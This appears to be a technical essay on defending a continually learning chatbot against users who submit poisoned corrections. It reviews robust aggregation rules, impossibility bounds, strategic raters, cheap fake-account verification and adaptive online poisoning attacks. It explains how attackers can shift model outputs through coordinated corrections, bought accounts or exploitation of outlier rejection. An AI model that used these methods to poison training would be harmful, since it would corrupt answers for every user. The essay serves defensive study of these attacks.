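$$\mathrm{LrMean}_L(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{clip}\Big(\theta_i\;\Big|\;\text{centre }\mathrm{QrMed}_{L/4}(\theta),\ \text{radius }\tfrac{Ln}{4}\Big)$$

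Here n is the number of people who scored the item. In the attack, the centre is 6 × 0.025 = 0.15 and the radius is 0.1 × 14/4 = 0.35. The attackers' scores shrink to 0.15 + 0.35 = 0.5, the honest zeros do not change, and the average is 5/14, or about 0.36.

The proof adds up three effects of removing one user. The radius changes by L/4, and the centre moves by at most L/4. The average also loses one term, which shifts it by at most about twice the radius divided by n, or L/2. The total is L. The radius can grow with n because each user's weight in the average shrinks at the same rate.

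If all the scores lie between −Δ and Δ, the rule returns their exact average once the number of users, n, reaches 8Δ/L. With L = 0.1, that means 80 users for scores between −1 and 1, and 80,000 for scores between −1,000 and 1,000.

### How large L should be

The table shows that the effect of setting L to 0.1 depends on the scale. Ten attackers can barely move the regularized median on a scale from 0 to 1,000, but on a scale from 0 to 1 they can move it to 0.6. That is only slightly better protection than a plain average, which they can move to 0.71.

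An operator therefore has to choose L in relation to the range of possible scores. Suppose scores range from 0 to R and the default is 0. Under any rule that limits each user's influence to L, moving a score to R takes at least R/L users. To keep ten attackers from moving a score on a 0-to-1 scale by more than 0.1, the operator must set L to at most 0.01. A full correction then takes at least 100 users, and four honest users who are right and unopposed can move the score at most 4% of the way.

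No value of L can make four honest corrections count in full while ten false ones count for little. The operator would need other information, such as an account's record or a check of the correction itself.

### Mehestan and the problem of different scales

Unlike the users in the example so far, real people score on different scales. One reviewer's "weak accept" may express as much enthusiasm as another's "strong accept". In the paper's illustration, four items have true scores of −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half the users score the first three items as −3, −2 and 0, and the other half score the last three as 0, 4 and 6. All the users agree about the items, but they use different units and zero points, and nobody has scored all four.

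Stretching each user's scores to run from 0 to 1, the obvious remedy, can make groups that agree appear to disagree. Here the first group's scores become 0, 1/3 and 1, and the second group's become 0, 2/3 and 1, so the groups appear to disagree about both of the items they have in common. Allouah and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on both steps, any method that rescales each user separately and then combines scores item by item will sometimes fail to recover preferences that everybody shares. In their counterexample, each user scores the two worst items and one other. Stretching gives that other item a 1 whether it is slightly better or far better than those two, so nearly all the items end up with the same score.

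Mehestan, the paper's full algorithm, therefore compares users with one another. It works in four steps:

1. It stretches each user's scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. For each pair of users who have both given different scores to the same two items, it calculates how much wider one user's gaps are than the other's. Each ratio acts as a vote on how to rescale a user, and LrMean combines the votes.
3. It compares the rescaled scores on shared items to find how far to shift each user up or down, again using LrMean.
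4. It combines the adjusted scores for each item with QrMed.

In the illustration, both groups place the second and third items the same distance apart after stretching, so neither group's scores need rescaling. The second group's scores for those items are 1/3 lower than the first group's. If the groups are equal in size and large enough, Mehestan lowers the first group's scores by 1/6 and raises the second group's by 1/6. The four items then score −1/6, 1/6, 5/6 and 7/6, which are the true scores divided by three, plus a half.

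Comparing users lets attackers try to shrink an honest user's scale until that user seems indifferent. Mehestan limits this by running every robust step with L/7 instead of L. One user can then change an item's score by at most L/7 through the rescaling, 5L/7 through the shifts and L/7 through the final vote, for a total of at most L.

Allouah and colleagues prove that Mehestan recovers shared preferences, up to a change of scale, if every pair of users is comparable and enough people score each item. The sufficient number is

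$$N_0=\frac{8}{L}\left(\frac{\text{largest gap between true scores}}{\text{smallest nonzero gap}}\right)^2$$

For the four items, the gaps are 4 and 1, so with L = 0.1 the formula requires 1,280 people per item. The published proof uses L in a step where the algorithm uses L/7, so the general guarantee may require seven times as many. The formula has to cover the worst case, but in this illustration 82 people in each group are enough.

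### Tests on simulated voters

The team tested Mehestan on simulated votes. They gave each of 300 items a true score, and each of 150 voters a random scale and zero point. Half the voters never scored the best fifth of the items, and the other half never scored the worst fifth. They measured success by the correlation between the combined scores and the true ones, over 20 repetitions.

In the main test with attackers, honest voters each scored about 8% of the items, while attackers scored all of them, and every attacker submitted the same random numbers. If 10% of 150 voters were attackers, an average item would have 15 malicious scores and about 11 honest ones. The test therefore covers cases where attackers are a small share of all voters but a majority of those who scored a given item.

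The ordinary median failed to recover the true scores with or without attackers. Mehestan recovered them once honest voters scored enough items, but stretching each voter's scores and taking the median did not. When voters scored very few items, as would often happen with user corrections, Mehestan did worse than this simpler method because too few voters had scored the same items.

Setting L to 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly when everyone was honest, and it made Mehestan more resistant to attackers. With no limit on influence, attackers could distort the scales, and Mehestan did poorly. In further tests, a few of the true scores were extreme. These extreme scores badly hurt the simpler methods, because stretching squeezes all the ordinary items together, but affected Mehestan less.

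The simulated voters were easier to handle than real ones. Honest voters differed only in their scales, and attackers submitted random numbers instead of trying to promote one chosen item. The F·L limit covers any attack, but the experiments do not show how accurate the combined scores would remain under a targeted one.

### Recovering a majority's view

Mehestan's theorem covers only preferences that everyone shares. Allouah and colleagues conjecture that no rule with bounded influence can, in general, recover what a majority of sufficiently active voters prefers.

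An example with one item on a fixed scale shows why. Suppose 501 users submit 1,000 and 500 submit 0, and the rule must return the majority's score. If one user who submitted 1,000 leaves, there is no majority. If a new user then submits 0, the majority's score becomes 0. The result has to fall from 1,000 to 0 over two changes, neither of which may move it by more than L.

The conjecture itself is harder to settle, because a voting rule only has to recover preferences up to a change of scale. It might shrink all its scores towards zero as the vote became closer, so that they changed smoothly when the majority switched sides. The regularized median does something similar with a single item. If 501 users give a score of 1,000 and 500 give 0, it returns 0.1.

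### Tournesol

Hoang and others have built these rules into Tournesol, a platform where volunteers compare YouTube videos and their combined judgments produce recommendations. *Tournesol* (2021) gives the project's aim as a large, secure database of reliable human judgments, and says the project critically needs many contributors from a diverse population. Limiting each user's influence adds to that need, because with a low L, more people must agree before a score can move far.

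Tournesol's *Pipeline*, the documentation for its software, lists the default settings, though the live site may use others. The software spreads trust from pre-trusted accounts to the users they vouch for, and uses that trust to weight each account's votes. It then turns each person's comparisons into scores, aligns the scores with Mehestan at L = 0.1, and combines them item by item.

By default, a group of at most 100 users serves as the reference for aligning everyone else. This greatly reduces computation, since the original algorithm may have to compare every pair of users on every pair of items. But Allouah and colleagues warn that rules based on a reference group usually lack bounded influence, because the result can jump when the group's membership changes. Their proof may therefore not cover this version.

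The final step defaults to a regularized 20% quantile, also with L = 0.1, instead of the regularized median. A 20% quantile is the value with a fifth of the scores below it, so a video needs high scores from about four fifths of its raters to do well. Ignoring the regularization, this rule would defeat the ten attackers in the running example, because the 20% quantile of four scores of 0 and ten of 1,000 is 0. But the rule also makes it easier to bury an item. Three attackers who submit 0 would outweigh 11 honest users who submit 1,000.

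That trade-off suits a recommender better than a chatbot. A recommender loses little by overlooking one good video, but a chatbot can do as much harm by suppressing a true statement as by spreading a false one.

### From scores to a model's weights

Part of the guarantee carries over to a language model. Suppose each user's input is a vector x_i of proposed changes to the weights, and the operator chooses the update z that minimises

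$$\frac{\lVert z\rVert^2}{2L}+\sum_i\lVert z-x_i\rVert$$

Each user still pulls with a force of at most one, so the earlier argument holds, and removing a user moves the update by a distance of at most L. To a first approximation, this changes the log-probability of any answer by at most L times the length of that log-probability's gradient.

In a vote, the rule ignores users who have not scored an item. A vector, however, has a value for every weight, so a correction about something else acts much like a vote for no change on this topic. If 986 of the 1,000 users wrote about other things, their inputs would help limit the ten attackers' influence, but they would limit honest users' influence on that topic just as much. To ignore users who did not address a topic, the operator would have to sort corrections by topic and combine each topic separately. Attackers could then word their corrections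 to fall under a topic that few honest users correct.

Aligning people's rating scales also becomes harder. Mehestan relies on users who have scored the same items, but chatbot users mostly rate answers in their own private conversations. When a user has no scored items in common with others, Mehestan leaves that user's stretched scores as they are.

Even a small, bounded change in probability can change the model's answer. Suppose a model gives a true answer a probability of 52% and a false one 48%, and always outputs the more likely one. The log-odds in favour of the true answer are ln(0.52/0.48), or about 0.08. A single user who could shift the log-odds by 0.1 toward the false answer would make the model output it to everyone.

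An operator could instead apply these rules to users' ratings of individual claims, then train the model on the combined scores. The rules would limit users' influence on the scores, but not on what the model learns from them, since training on one claim can change answers about others. The limit would also apply to each calculation separately, so small permitted shifts can add up over many updates.

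## What no aggregation rule can guarantee

No aggregation rule can completely prevent attackers from influencing the model. Honest users disagree, so attackers can submit exactly what an honest minority might have submitted, and a rule that uses only the submissions has to treat the two groups alike. Researchers have used this fact to derive lower bounds on the error of any aggregation rule. These bounds range from negligible to alarming, depending on how much honest users are assumed to differ.

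### The argument from averaging

*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) argues that nobody can build a large model that is both highly accurate and secure. The paper estimates that a billion people typing 300 words a day each would produce about 10¹⁵ words in a decade, a hundred times as many as all the world's books contain. Developers who want accuracy therefore use unchecked text from the public, some of which comes from attackers. User corrections are by definition this kind of text.

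Training on user corrections consists largely of averaging users' gradients. In the simplest learning problem, user i has a vector x_i and the model must minimise the sum of ‖θ − x_i‖² over all users. The solution is the average of the x_i. A training method that resisted poisoning on every problem would have to resist it on this one, so any limit on secure averaging also limits every general method. Some particular learning problems may still be easier to protect.

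El-Mhamdi and colleagues then argue that honest users' vectors differ a great deal. People finish the sentence "the greatest tennis player of all time is" with different names, and collecting more data from each of them would not make them agree. Most users supply little data, which adds random variation to these lasting differences. The operator also does not know which users are honest.

### Two readings of the same data

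Suppose there are n users, f of them attackers, and every user's vector lies within a distance Δ of zero. For any rule F, there are inputs and a possible set H of honest users for which

$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_H\rVert\;\ge\;\frac{f}{n-f}\,\Delta$$

where x̄_H is the honest users' average. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove this by describing one dataset in two ways. Pick any direction u of length one. Let n − f users send −Δu and let the other f send +Δu. Perhaps the f users at +Δu are the attackers, in which case the honest average is −Δu. But perhaps they are honest, and the attackers are f of the users who sent −Δu. The honest average is then

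$$-\Delta u+\frac{2f}{n-f}\,\Delta u$$

The rule receives the same inputs in both cases, so it must give the same result. The two possible averages are 2fΔ/(n − f) apart, so that result must be at least fΔ/(n − f) from one of them.

Suppose 1,000 users rate an answer, ten of them are attackers, and the operator sees 990 ratings of −1 and ten of +1. If the attackers gave the ten +1 ratings, the honest users' average is −1. If the attackers all gave −1, the honest average is about −0.98. The ratings are the same in both cases, so the best a rule can do is return about −0.99, which limits the error to about 0.01 in either case.

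An error of 0.01 would hardly worry an operator, but the bound can be much higher on a single topic. The same formula applies to each topic separately, with the attackers' share within that topic in place of their global share. If five of the 14 people who rate an answer are attackers, no rule can guarantee an error below 5/9 of Δ, or 0.56 on this scale.

### One attacker per thousand and a trillion weights

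To show how serious the limit is, El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider a model with 10¹² weights and one attacker among every thousand users. They conclude that no rule can guarantee a squared error below 10⁶. The figure assumes that Δ grows like √d, where d is the number of weights. This is reasonable if each entry in a user's vector is about 1, since by Pythagoras' theorem the whole vector then has length √d. Here Δ is a million, and

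$$\frac{f}{n-f}\,\Delta\approx\frac{1}{999}\times10^6\approx1{,}000$$

An error of 1,000 is only a thousandth of the radius. Spread evenly over the weights, it would shift each one by 0.001, whereas a typical entry in one user's vector is 1. The figure of 10⁶ is large mainly because the model has a trillion weights and the error is squared. The authors nevertheless take such figures to mean that a rule can guarantee little about accuracy.

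An attacker could put all of the error into the direction that most favours a false answer instead of spreading it evenly. But the proof applies to that direction only if an honest minority could plausibly have sent vectors of length one million along it.

The limit also gives no reason to prefer an elaborate rule. If the operator clips every input to length Δ and takes a plain average, attackers can move the result at most 2fΔ/n from the honest average, which is less than twice the lower limit. No rule can improve on clipping by more than a factor of two unless the operator knows something beyond the radius about how honest users differ.

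### Why the limit covers ordinary corrections

Most theorists let attackers send any vector they like, whereas chatbot users submit only text and ratings. The 2022 equivalence theorem of Farhadkhani and colleagues narrows this gap for systems that tie personal models to a shared one. Training minimises

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i,\mathcal{D}_i)+\sum_i \mathcal{R}(\rho,\theta_i)$$

where user i has dataset 𝒟_i and personal model θ_i, ρ is the shared model, and the second sum penalises personal models for differing from it. Besides convex losses, the theorem assumes a constant step size and a system in which anyone who supplies enough honest data ends up with the personal model they want. Poisoned data can then steer the shared model as close as the attacker wishes to any target that converging made-up gradients can reach, and the reverse also holds.

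The harder half of the proof converts gradients into data. Farhadkhani and colleagues find a personal model that would produce almost exactly the vector that the attacker's gradients converge to. The attacker then submits the answers that model would give to a large number of random questions. By assumption, the system learns that personal model from the answers, which moves the shared model to the attacker's target.

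Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that linear and logistic regression meet the learning condition. Deep networks generally don't, because swapping two neurons changes the weights without changing any output, so no amount of data can single out one set of weights. The theory can still apply if the operator freezes every layer but the last. In a test on handwritten digits with ten honest users holding 6,000 images each, one attacker with 2,000 images made the shared model classify every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on. The attacker's images had pixel values outside the normal range, and an attack with normal values needed far more images.

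The theorem matters here because it means that limits on what can be guaranteed against gradient attacks also apply to poisoned data. As a result, with f attackers among n users, no algorithm of this kind can guarantee an error smaller than f/(n − f) times the largest distance between two honest users' preferred models. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues object in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) that the equivalence holds only for training with a plain average, not for robust rules.

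The argument from two readings does not need the equivalence, however. Its attackers send only what honest users might have sent, so they can produce the same vectors by submitting the same corrections. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, use this idea to prove a limit for poisoned data directly. For training methods that work from gradients, the worst-case error is at least of the order of

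$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}$$

Here ζ² is the largest variance among honest users' gradients, and μ measures how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. They also show that a trimmed mean with momentum reaches this level even when attackers send arbitrary vectors. The result covers some non-convex losses, but not language models in general.

Attackers who can only supply data can also destabilize the model less than attackers who can send arbitrary vectors. Boudou and colleagues measure instability by how much the final model can change when one honest training example changes, which affects how well the model handles new cases. For convex losses and a rule with optimal error, f attackers among n users add instability of order f/(n − f) by poisoning data. With arbitrary vectors, they add at least order √(f/(n − 2f)) once they make up a third of users. At exactly a third, these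 expressions equal 0.5 and 1, and the gap widens as the attackers approach half. But this comparison assumes that data poisoners fix their whole dataset before training starts, and people who correct a live chatbot can keep submitting corrections.

### How much honest users differ

The trillion-weight example becomes far less alarming if the operator can assume that honest users' variance is at most σ² in every direction. An honest minority then cannot be both large and remote. In the second reading of the data, a fraction p = f/(n − f) of honest users sit at +Δu and the rest at −Δu, so their variance along u is 4p(1 − p)Δ². Setting this equal to σ² turns the lower limit into

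$$p\,\Delta=\frac{\sigma}{2}\sqrt{\frac{f}{n-2f}}$$

This limit on the error no longer depends on the number of weights. With one attacker per thousand users, it is about 0.016σ. If honest entries vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, σ is 1 while Δ is still about a million, so the limit falls from 1,000 to 0.016. Spectral filtering comes within a constant factor of this limit, at least in theory.

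For the limit to reach 1,000, honest users must have a standard deviation of about 63,000 along a single direction. That is only 0.4% of the total variance that vectors of length one million could have. The pessimistic figure is about right if honest disagreement is concentrated in a few hundred directions instead of being spread over a trillion. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also cite evidence that the lengths of gradients from language data follow a power law, so a few honest users may lie extremely far from the rest. The dispute depends largely on σ, which the theorists do not estimate for people who correct a chatbot.

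An operator who fine-tunes a model by training a small added module may adjust ten million weights instead of a trillion. If Δ still grows like √d, it falls to about 3,200 and the error in the example falls to about 3. But the error is still a thousandth of the radius, so the attackers have lost no influence relative to any single honest user. Restricting training to fewer directions may also concentrate disagreement among honest users in the directions that remain.

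Another complication makes the operator's position worse. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, point out that a fixed limit on variance fails even in ordinary least-squares regression, where honest gradients can move further apart as the model gets worse. They allow the honest variance to grow with the average gradient ḡ:

$$\text{honest variance}\;\le\;G^2+B^2\,\lVert\bar g\rVert^2$$

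Under this assumption, the breakdown point of every possible algorithm falls from 1/2 to 1/(2 + B²). If B² is 2, a quarter of users are enough to defeat any defence, and if it is 8, a tenth are enough. Below that point, the error is still at least

$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2$$

The proof again relies on two possible sets of honest users that fit the same data. But a worst-case limit does not predict what ordinary attacks achieve. In one experiment by Allouah and colleagues, seven honest participants each held a single, different data point, and three attackers tried four well-known attacks. Robust training still succeeded, although the older theory gave no guarantee in that setting.

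A model is much easier to protect when its users are similar. If all honest users draw their data from the same distribution and each supplies plenty of it, an honest majority is enough for secure learning, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge. Corrections to a well-known date should come close to meeting the first condition, since nearly everyone who knows the date will give the same one, but corrections about tennis players, vaccines or political parties will not. Even for the date, most users submit only one or two corrections, and the attackers must be a minority of those who correct it.

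### Users who misreport what they want

Some users may exaggerate their real preferences in their corrections to get the answers they want, without meaning to harm the model. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), people who rate answers start to rate strategically once they understand the aggregation rule. Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences.

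Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show how a rater can manipulate a rule that maximises total satisfaction. Suppose each answer is described by two features, with values (1/2, 1/2) for answer A and (3/4, 0) for answer B. One rater's satisfaction equals the value of the first feature, and the other's equals the value of the second. If both report honestly, the rule chooses A, which has a total of 1, over B, which has a total of 3/4. If the first rater also pretends to dislike the second feature as strongly as the other rater likes it, the two reports about that feature cancel and the rule chooses B. The first rater's satisfaction rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while the true total falls from 1 to 3/4.

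Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case where one strategic rater claims to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody. This reduces a published method's result from nearly the best possible to nearly worthless, however many honest raters there are.

Requiring strategyproofness can also greatly reduce satisfaction. The same paper proves that with k raters, every strategyproof method delivers at most 1/k of the best policy's satisfaction in the worst case. The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem on voting, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options. Suppose each rater has a favourite answer worth 1 to that rater and nothing to anyone else, while a compromise is worth 0.99 to everybody. Following any one rater gives an average satisfaction of 1/k, compared with 0.99 for the compromise.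 For a service with a million users, a strategyproof method therefore can't guarantee more than one millionth of the satisfaction that the best policy would deliver.

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result with an extra assumption, that the operator can adjust each feature of the model's answers independently of the others. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, then works as follows:

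1. From each rater's comparisons, it estimates how much that rater values each feature, using maximum likelihood.
2. It surrounds each estimate with a region that probably contains the true values. The region shrinks as the rater supplies more comparisons.
3. It picks one point from every rater's region and takes the median for each feature. Doing this for every possible choice of points gives a set of plausible medians.
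4. It scores each policy by its worst result over that set and selects the policy with the best score.

The median discourages exaggeration, because a rater whose value is already above the middle cannot move the median by reporting a higher one. Honesty is only approximately the best strategy, since errors in the estimates can shift the median in ways a rater might exploit. With m comparisons per rater and d features, the possible gain from lying is of the order of √(d/m), multiplied by a factor for how well the comparisons cover the possible policies. The loss in quality is at most of the order of

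$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+k\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}$$

again leaving out coverage, constants and logarithms. The second term grows with the number of raters unless each one supplies more data. With 1,000 raters and 100 features, getting it down to 0.1 takes ten billion comparisons from each rater. The algorithm may need far fewer in practice, but the proof does not promise it.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the operator already knows what each person reports wanting, and studies how to combine the reports. Two other strategyproof rules are possible in this setting. If each person's satisfaction is a weighted sum of fixed features, the operator can hold a separate vote on each question the model will face. Each vote counts only which answer a person prefers, so exaggerating has no effect. The operator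 can also pick one person at random and follow that person's wishes. When everybody agrees, both rules give the result everybody wants. Random choice can still be as wasteful as in the example of the compromise, so the 1/k limit still applies to it.

Another option is to pay people in ways that encourage truthful judgments even when nobody can check the answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes older schemes that do this, such as the Bayesian truth serum. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. On a public chatbot, payments would also give people a reason to open more accounts.

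Strategyproofness does little against poisoning because it removes the incentive to lie about one's preferences, and a poisoner may have no need to lie. A company that wants a chatbot to praise its product can honestly report that it prefers such answers.

### Accounts and people

The guarantees in this section and the previous two are based on the number of accounts, and one person can hold many. The standard result on fake accounts is from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack*, which studies networks of computers that know one another only through messages. Douceur proved that without a central authority to vouch that each identity belongs to a different participant, fake identities are always possible except under unrealistic conditions.

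Douceur found that the obvious substitutes for an authority do not fully prevent fake identities. A network can demand proof of resources from each newcomer, such as solving a puzzle that takes a lot of computation, but an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can still pass as ten participants. If the network does not test everyone at the same moment, the attacker can reuse one computer to create any number of identities. Letting existing members vouch for new ones also fails, because once enough fake members get in, they can vouch for an unlimited number of others.

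If a robust rule tolerates a fraction φ of bad identities and each attacker holds g identities, the rule tolerates only about a fraction φ/g of bad participants. For example, a rule that withstands attackers with 10% of accounts can withstand only about 0.1% of people attacking if each attacker runs 100 accounts.

A company that runs a chatbot can act as the central authority, so Douceur's theorem does not rule out a solution to fake accounts. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that trusted certification is the only approach that could eliminate them completely, but that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each person gets exactly one identity. Many services settle for verifying a phone number by text message.

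That check is cheap to defeat. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, introduces a daily price index for text-message verification in 197 countries and for more than 500 platforms. Sellers typically charge less than 30 US cents for a throwaway number, according to The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost* (2025) gives average prices of 8 cents for Facebook, 10 for X and Instagram, and 12 for Amazon.

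At 10 cents each, the 51 accounts needed to outvote 50 honest users on a question about a small company would cost about $5. Controlling 1% of the accounts on a service with ten million honest users would cost about $10,000. These sums cover only verification. Attackers would also have to operate the accounts convincingly, and the platform may still block them.

Stricter checks do raise the price of verifying a fake account. The University of Cambridge, where the index was developed, reports that verification for the US and the UK costs almost as little as for Russia, but that prices are high in Japan and Australia because of SIM costs and photo ID rules. An operator could also ask for identity documents, but few honest users would scan a passport to report one wrong date, while a determined attacker might well buy or steal a verified account. If the check drives away a larger proportion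 of honest users than of attackers, it increases the attackers' local share.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues doubt that attackers will stay in the minority, because generative AI makes fake accounts easier to run and their activity easier to fabricate. Once attackers control half the accounts, even the weak guarantees above no longer hold.

### Honest minorities that look like attackers

A rule that rejects outliers will sometimes reject people who are honest and right. Farhadkhani and colleagues, in their paper on the equivalence theorem, call it unethical to discard data merely for being unusual, since that amounts to ignoring minorities' views. They add that on subjects without a clear right answer, such as which words are abusive, an attacker can always claim to be an honest dissenter.

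Attackers can choose which honest users a rule ignores, even when the rule achieves the best possible order of error. Boudou and colleagues study one such rule, which averages the set of n − f inputs whose largest variance in any direction is smallest. Suppose three honest users send +1, three send −1, and three attackers send 2. The six values that vary least are the 1s and the 2s, so the rule discards the three honest users who sent −1 and returns 1.5, although the honest average is 0.

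Even without an extreme input, a small change in what one user sends can greatly change the rule's output. Suppose three users send −1, 0 and 0.99, and the rule averages the closest two. It averages 0 and 0.99 and returns about 0.5. If the middle user sends −0.02 instead, the closest two are −1 and −0.02, and the rule returns about −0.5.

Clipping and bounded influence disadvantage minorities less, because everyone's input still has some effect. But ordinary training may give minorities too little weight even with no attackers and no defence. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite research showing that reinforcement learning from pooled human feedback can do this.

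Robust rules can also fail a correct minority, because they estimate the average of honest users' ratings, which may be wrong. In the earlier example of 990 ratings of −1 and ten of +1, +1 might mean that the answer is dangerous. If the ten are pharmacists who have spotted a harmful dose and the other 990 raters are honest but mistaken, even a rule that identified every attacker perfectly would return about −0.98. To side with the pharmacists, the operator would need information beyond the ratings, such as the raters' qualifications or the dose printed on the drug's label.

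## Attackers who adapt while the model keeps learning

The limits described so far mostly apply to a single round of training, but a model that keeps learning may go through thousands. Attackers can adjust to each new version and spread an attack over so many updates that none of them looks unusual. They can also shift the standard the operator uses to recognise outliers. For example, if the operator judges corrections by their distance from the current model's answers, earlier attacks may already have changed those answers.

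### A steady push in one direction

Suppose the model's answer to some question is a single number θ, and honest users always submit 0. After each correction z, the operator moves θ towards it by a small step η times the gap, clipped at c:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta\,\mathrm{clip}(z_t-\theta_t,\,-c,\,c)$$

A share e of the corrections comes from attackers, who always submit a value so high that the clipped gap is c. While θ is below c, each honest correction pulls it back in proportion to θ, so the average movement per correction is

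$$\eta\,[\,e\,c-(1-e)\,\theta\,]$$

This is zero, and θ stops moving, at

$$\theta^\star=\frac{e}{1-e}\,c$$

With 1% attackers, θ settles at about 0.01c, however long the attack lasts. With a step size of η = 0.01, it covers half that distance in about 70 corrections. A smaller step slows the attack but doesn't change where θ settles.

As before, the outcome depends on the attackers' share of corrections on the topic. If they send five of every 14, θ settles at 0.56c. If they send more than half, θ passes c, and from then on the operator clips the honest corrections too. Each correction then moves θ by ηc(2e − 1) on average, and θ drifts without limit as long as the attackers keep submitting higher values.

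### When rejection removes the honest users

Under clipping, attackers don't need to know θ, because any enormous value pushes it as far as clipping allows. If the operator instead discards every correction more than c away from θ, attackers have to stay just inside that limit and follow the model as it moves. Attackers who manage this can do more damage than they could under clipping.

Suppose half the honest users submit −1 and half submit +1, and c is 1.2. At first every honest correction is within the limit. Once attackers push θ past 0.2, the operator discards the −1s as too far away, so they no longer balance the +1s. The table shows where θ ends up if the steps are small enough for chance variation not to matter.

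| Attackers' share | Clipping | Rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 40% | 1.4 | no limit |

When attackers send 20% of the corrections, rejection lets them move θ beyond any value an honest user submitted. At 40%, the operator eventually discards every honest correction and follows only the attackers. This happens whenever attackers send more than a third of the corrections, because they then outnumber the users at +1, the only honest users whose corrections are still accepted. Even without attackers, a long run of +1s could by chance push θ past 0.2, after which it would settle at 1.

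### Dragging the average

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studied this kind of attack on software that guards computer networks. The detector learns the average of normal traffic and flags any request farther than a set radius from it. An attacker sends harmless requests just inside the radius, and each one moves the average towards a planned attack until the detector accepts the attack.

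The effort this takes depends on how much the detector remembers. Let n be the number of requests it starts with, i the number the attacker sends, and D the distance the average has moved, measured in radii. If the attacker supplies all the new data, then

$$D\le\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{i}{n}\Big)\ \text{with the full history},\qquad D=\frac{i}{n}\ \text{with a fixed window of size } n$$

With n = 1,000, moving the average by five radii takes at least 147,000 requests against a detector that keeps every request, but only 5,000 against one with a fixed window. The 5,000 figure is an expected value if the detector drops a random old request for each new one. The detector that keeps every request also adapts slowly when normal traffic really changes.

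When attackers supply a share e of the traffic, the average moves by at most e/(1 − e) radii, the same formula as above. In this version of the theory, honest requests count in full however far away they are, so the limit holds even if attackers are a majority. Kloft and Laskov then let the detector reject honest requests and added a safeguard. The operator tracks the share of normal traffic that the detector rejects. If that share exceeds a threshold, the operator restores a safe version and suspends learning. With 5% attackers and a threshold of 0.5%, the limit rises only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii.

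Attackers would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the exploit, according to calculations for 20 kinds of exploit on recorded web traffic. For one exploit, the calculated share was 15.2%, and a simulated attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. The safeguard would be harder to apply to a chatbot, because the operator would need corrections known to be honest. An attacker could also trigger it on purpose to stop the model from learning.

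*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) studies an attacker who knows a whole stream of 400 training examples in advance and can alter a limited number of them. Attacks that exploited the order of the examples did more harm than attacks that ignored it. When the step size was constant or shrank slowly, an attacker who cared only about the final classifier did best by altering examples near the end, while one who wanted to do harm throughout usually did better by starting early. When the step size shrank rapidly, early examples mattered most for both goals, and the attacks worked especially well.

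No chatbot user can see future corrections, but a group that wants to influence answers on a particular day could wait until shortly before then to attack. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest averaging the classifiers from the latter half of training so that the resulting model doesn't depend heavily on a few examples, but they did not test this.

*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) claims to give the first theoretical guarantees for defences in this setting, although Kloft and Laskov had proved guarantees for anomaly detection nine years earlier.

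### A certificate against attackers who watch the model

In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) set out to prove a certificate, meaning a limit that holds for any adaptive attacker. Their attacker sees the model's weights after every update and can base each move on everything that has happened so far.

At each step the model receives one data point. With probability ε it comes from the attacker, who may choose any point z in an allowed set 𝒜. Otherwise it comes from honest users. An update rule then uses the data point to change the model's weights from θ to θ′. This makes the attacker's task a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choices in which the next state depends only on the current state, the action taken and chance. The state is θ, the action is z, and the reward is the harm h(θ), such as the model's error on questions the attacker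 cares about. The attacker aims to maximize the long-run average harm.

Nobody can check every possible strategy, but duality, a standard technique in optimization, provides a shortcut. For any function λ of the weights, the average harm is at most

$$M=\sup_{\theta,\;z\in\mathcal A}\Big\{h(\theta)+\mathbb E[\lambda(\theta')]-\lambda(\theta)\Big\}$$

The symbol sup means the highest value over all weights and all allowed data points. The function λ measures stored-up damage, since an attacker may accept little harm now to reach weights that allow more harm later. The limit holds because the harm at step t is at most M + λ(θ_t) − 𝔼[λ(θ_{t+1})]. Summed over many steps, every λ term cancels on average except the first and the last, and dividing by the number of steps makes those two negligible if λ is bounded. Any bounded λ gives a valid limit, so the operator tries to find one that gives a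 low limit.

**Mean estimation.** A model that estimates an average gives a simple example. The update is θ′ = (1 − η)θ + ηz, honest values have mean 0 and variance s², attackers must stay within R of 0, and the harm is θ². Choosing λ(θ) = θ²/η gives

$$M=(1-\eta)\,\varepsilon^2R^2+\eta\,\big(\varepsilon R^2+(1-\varepsilon)s^2\big)$$

For small steps, this is close to ε²R². Attackers can reach that level by always sending R, which makes the estimate settle around εR, so watching the model gains them almost nothing in this problem.

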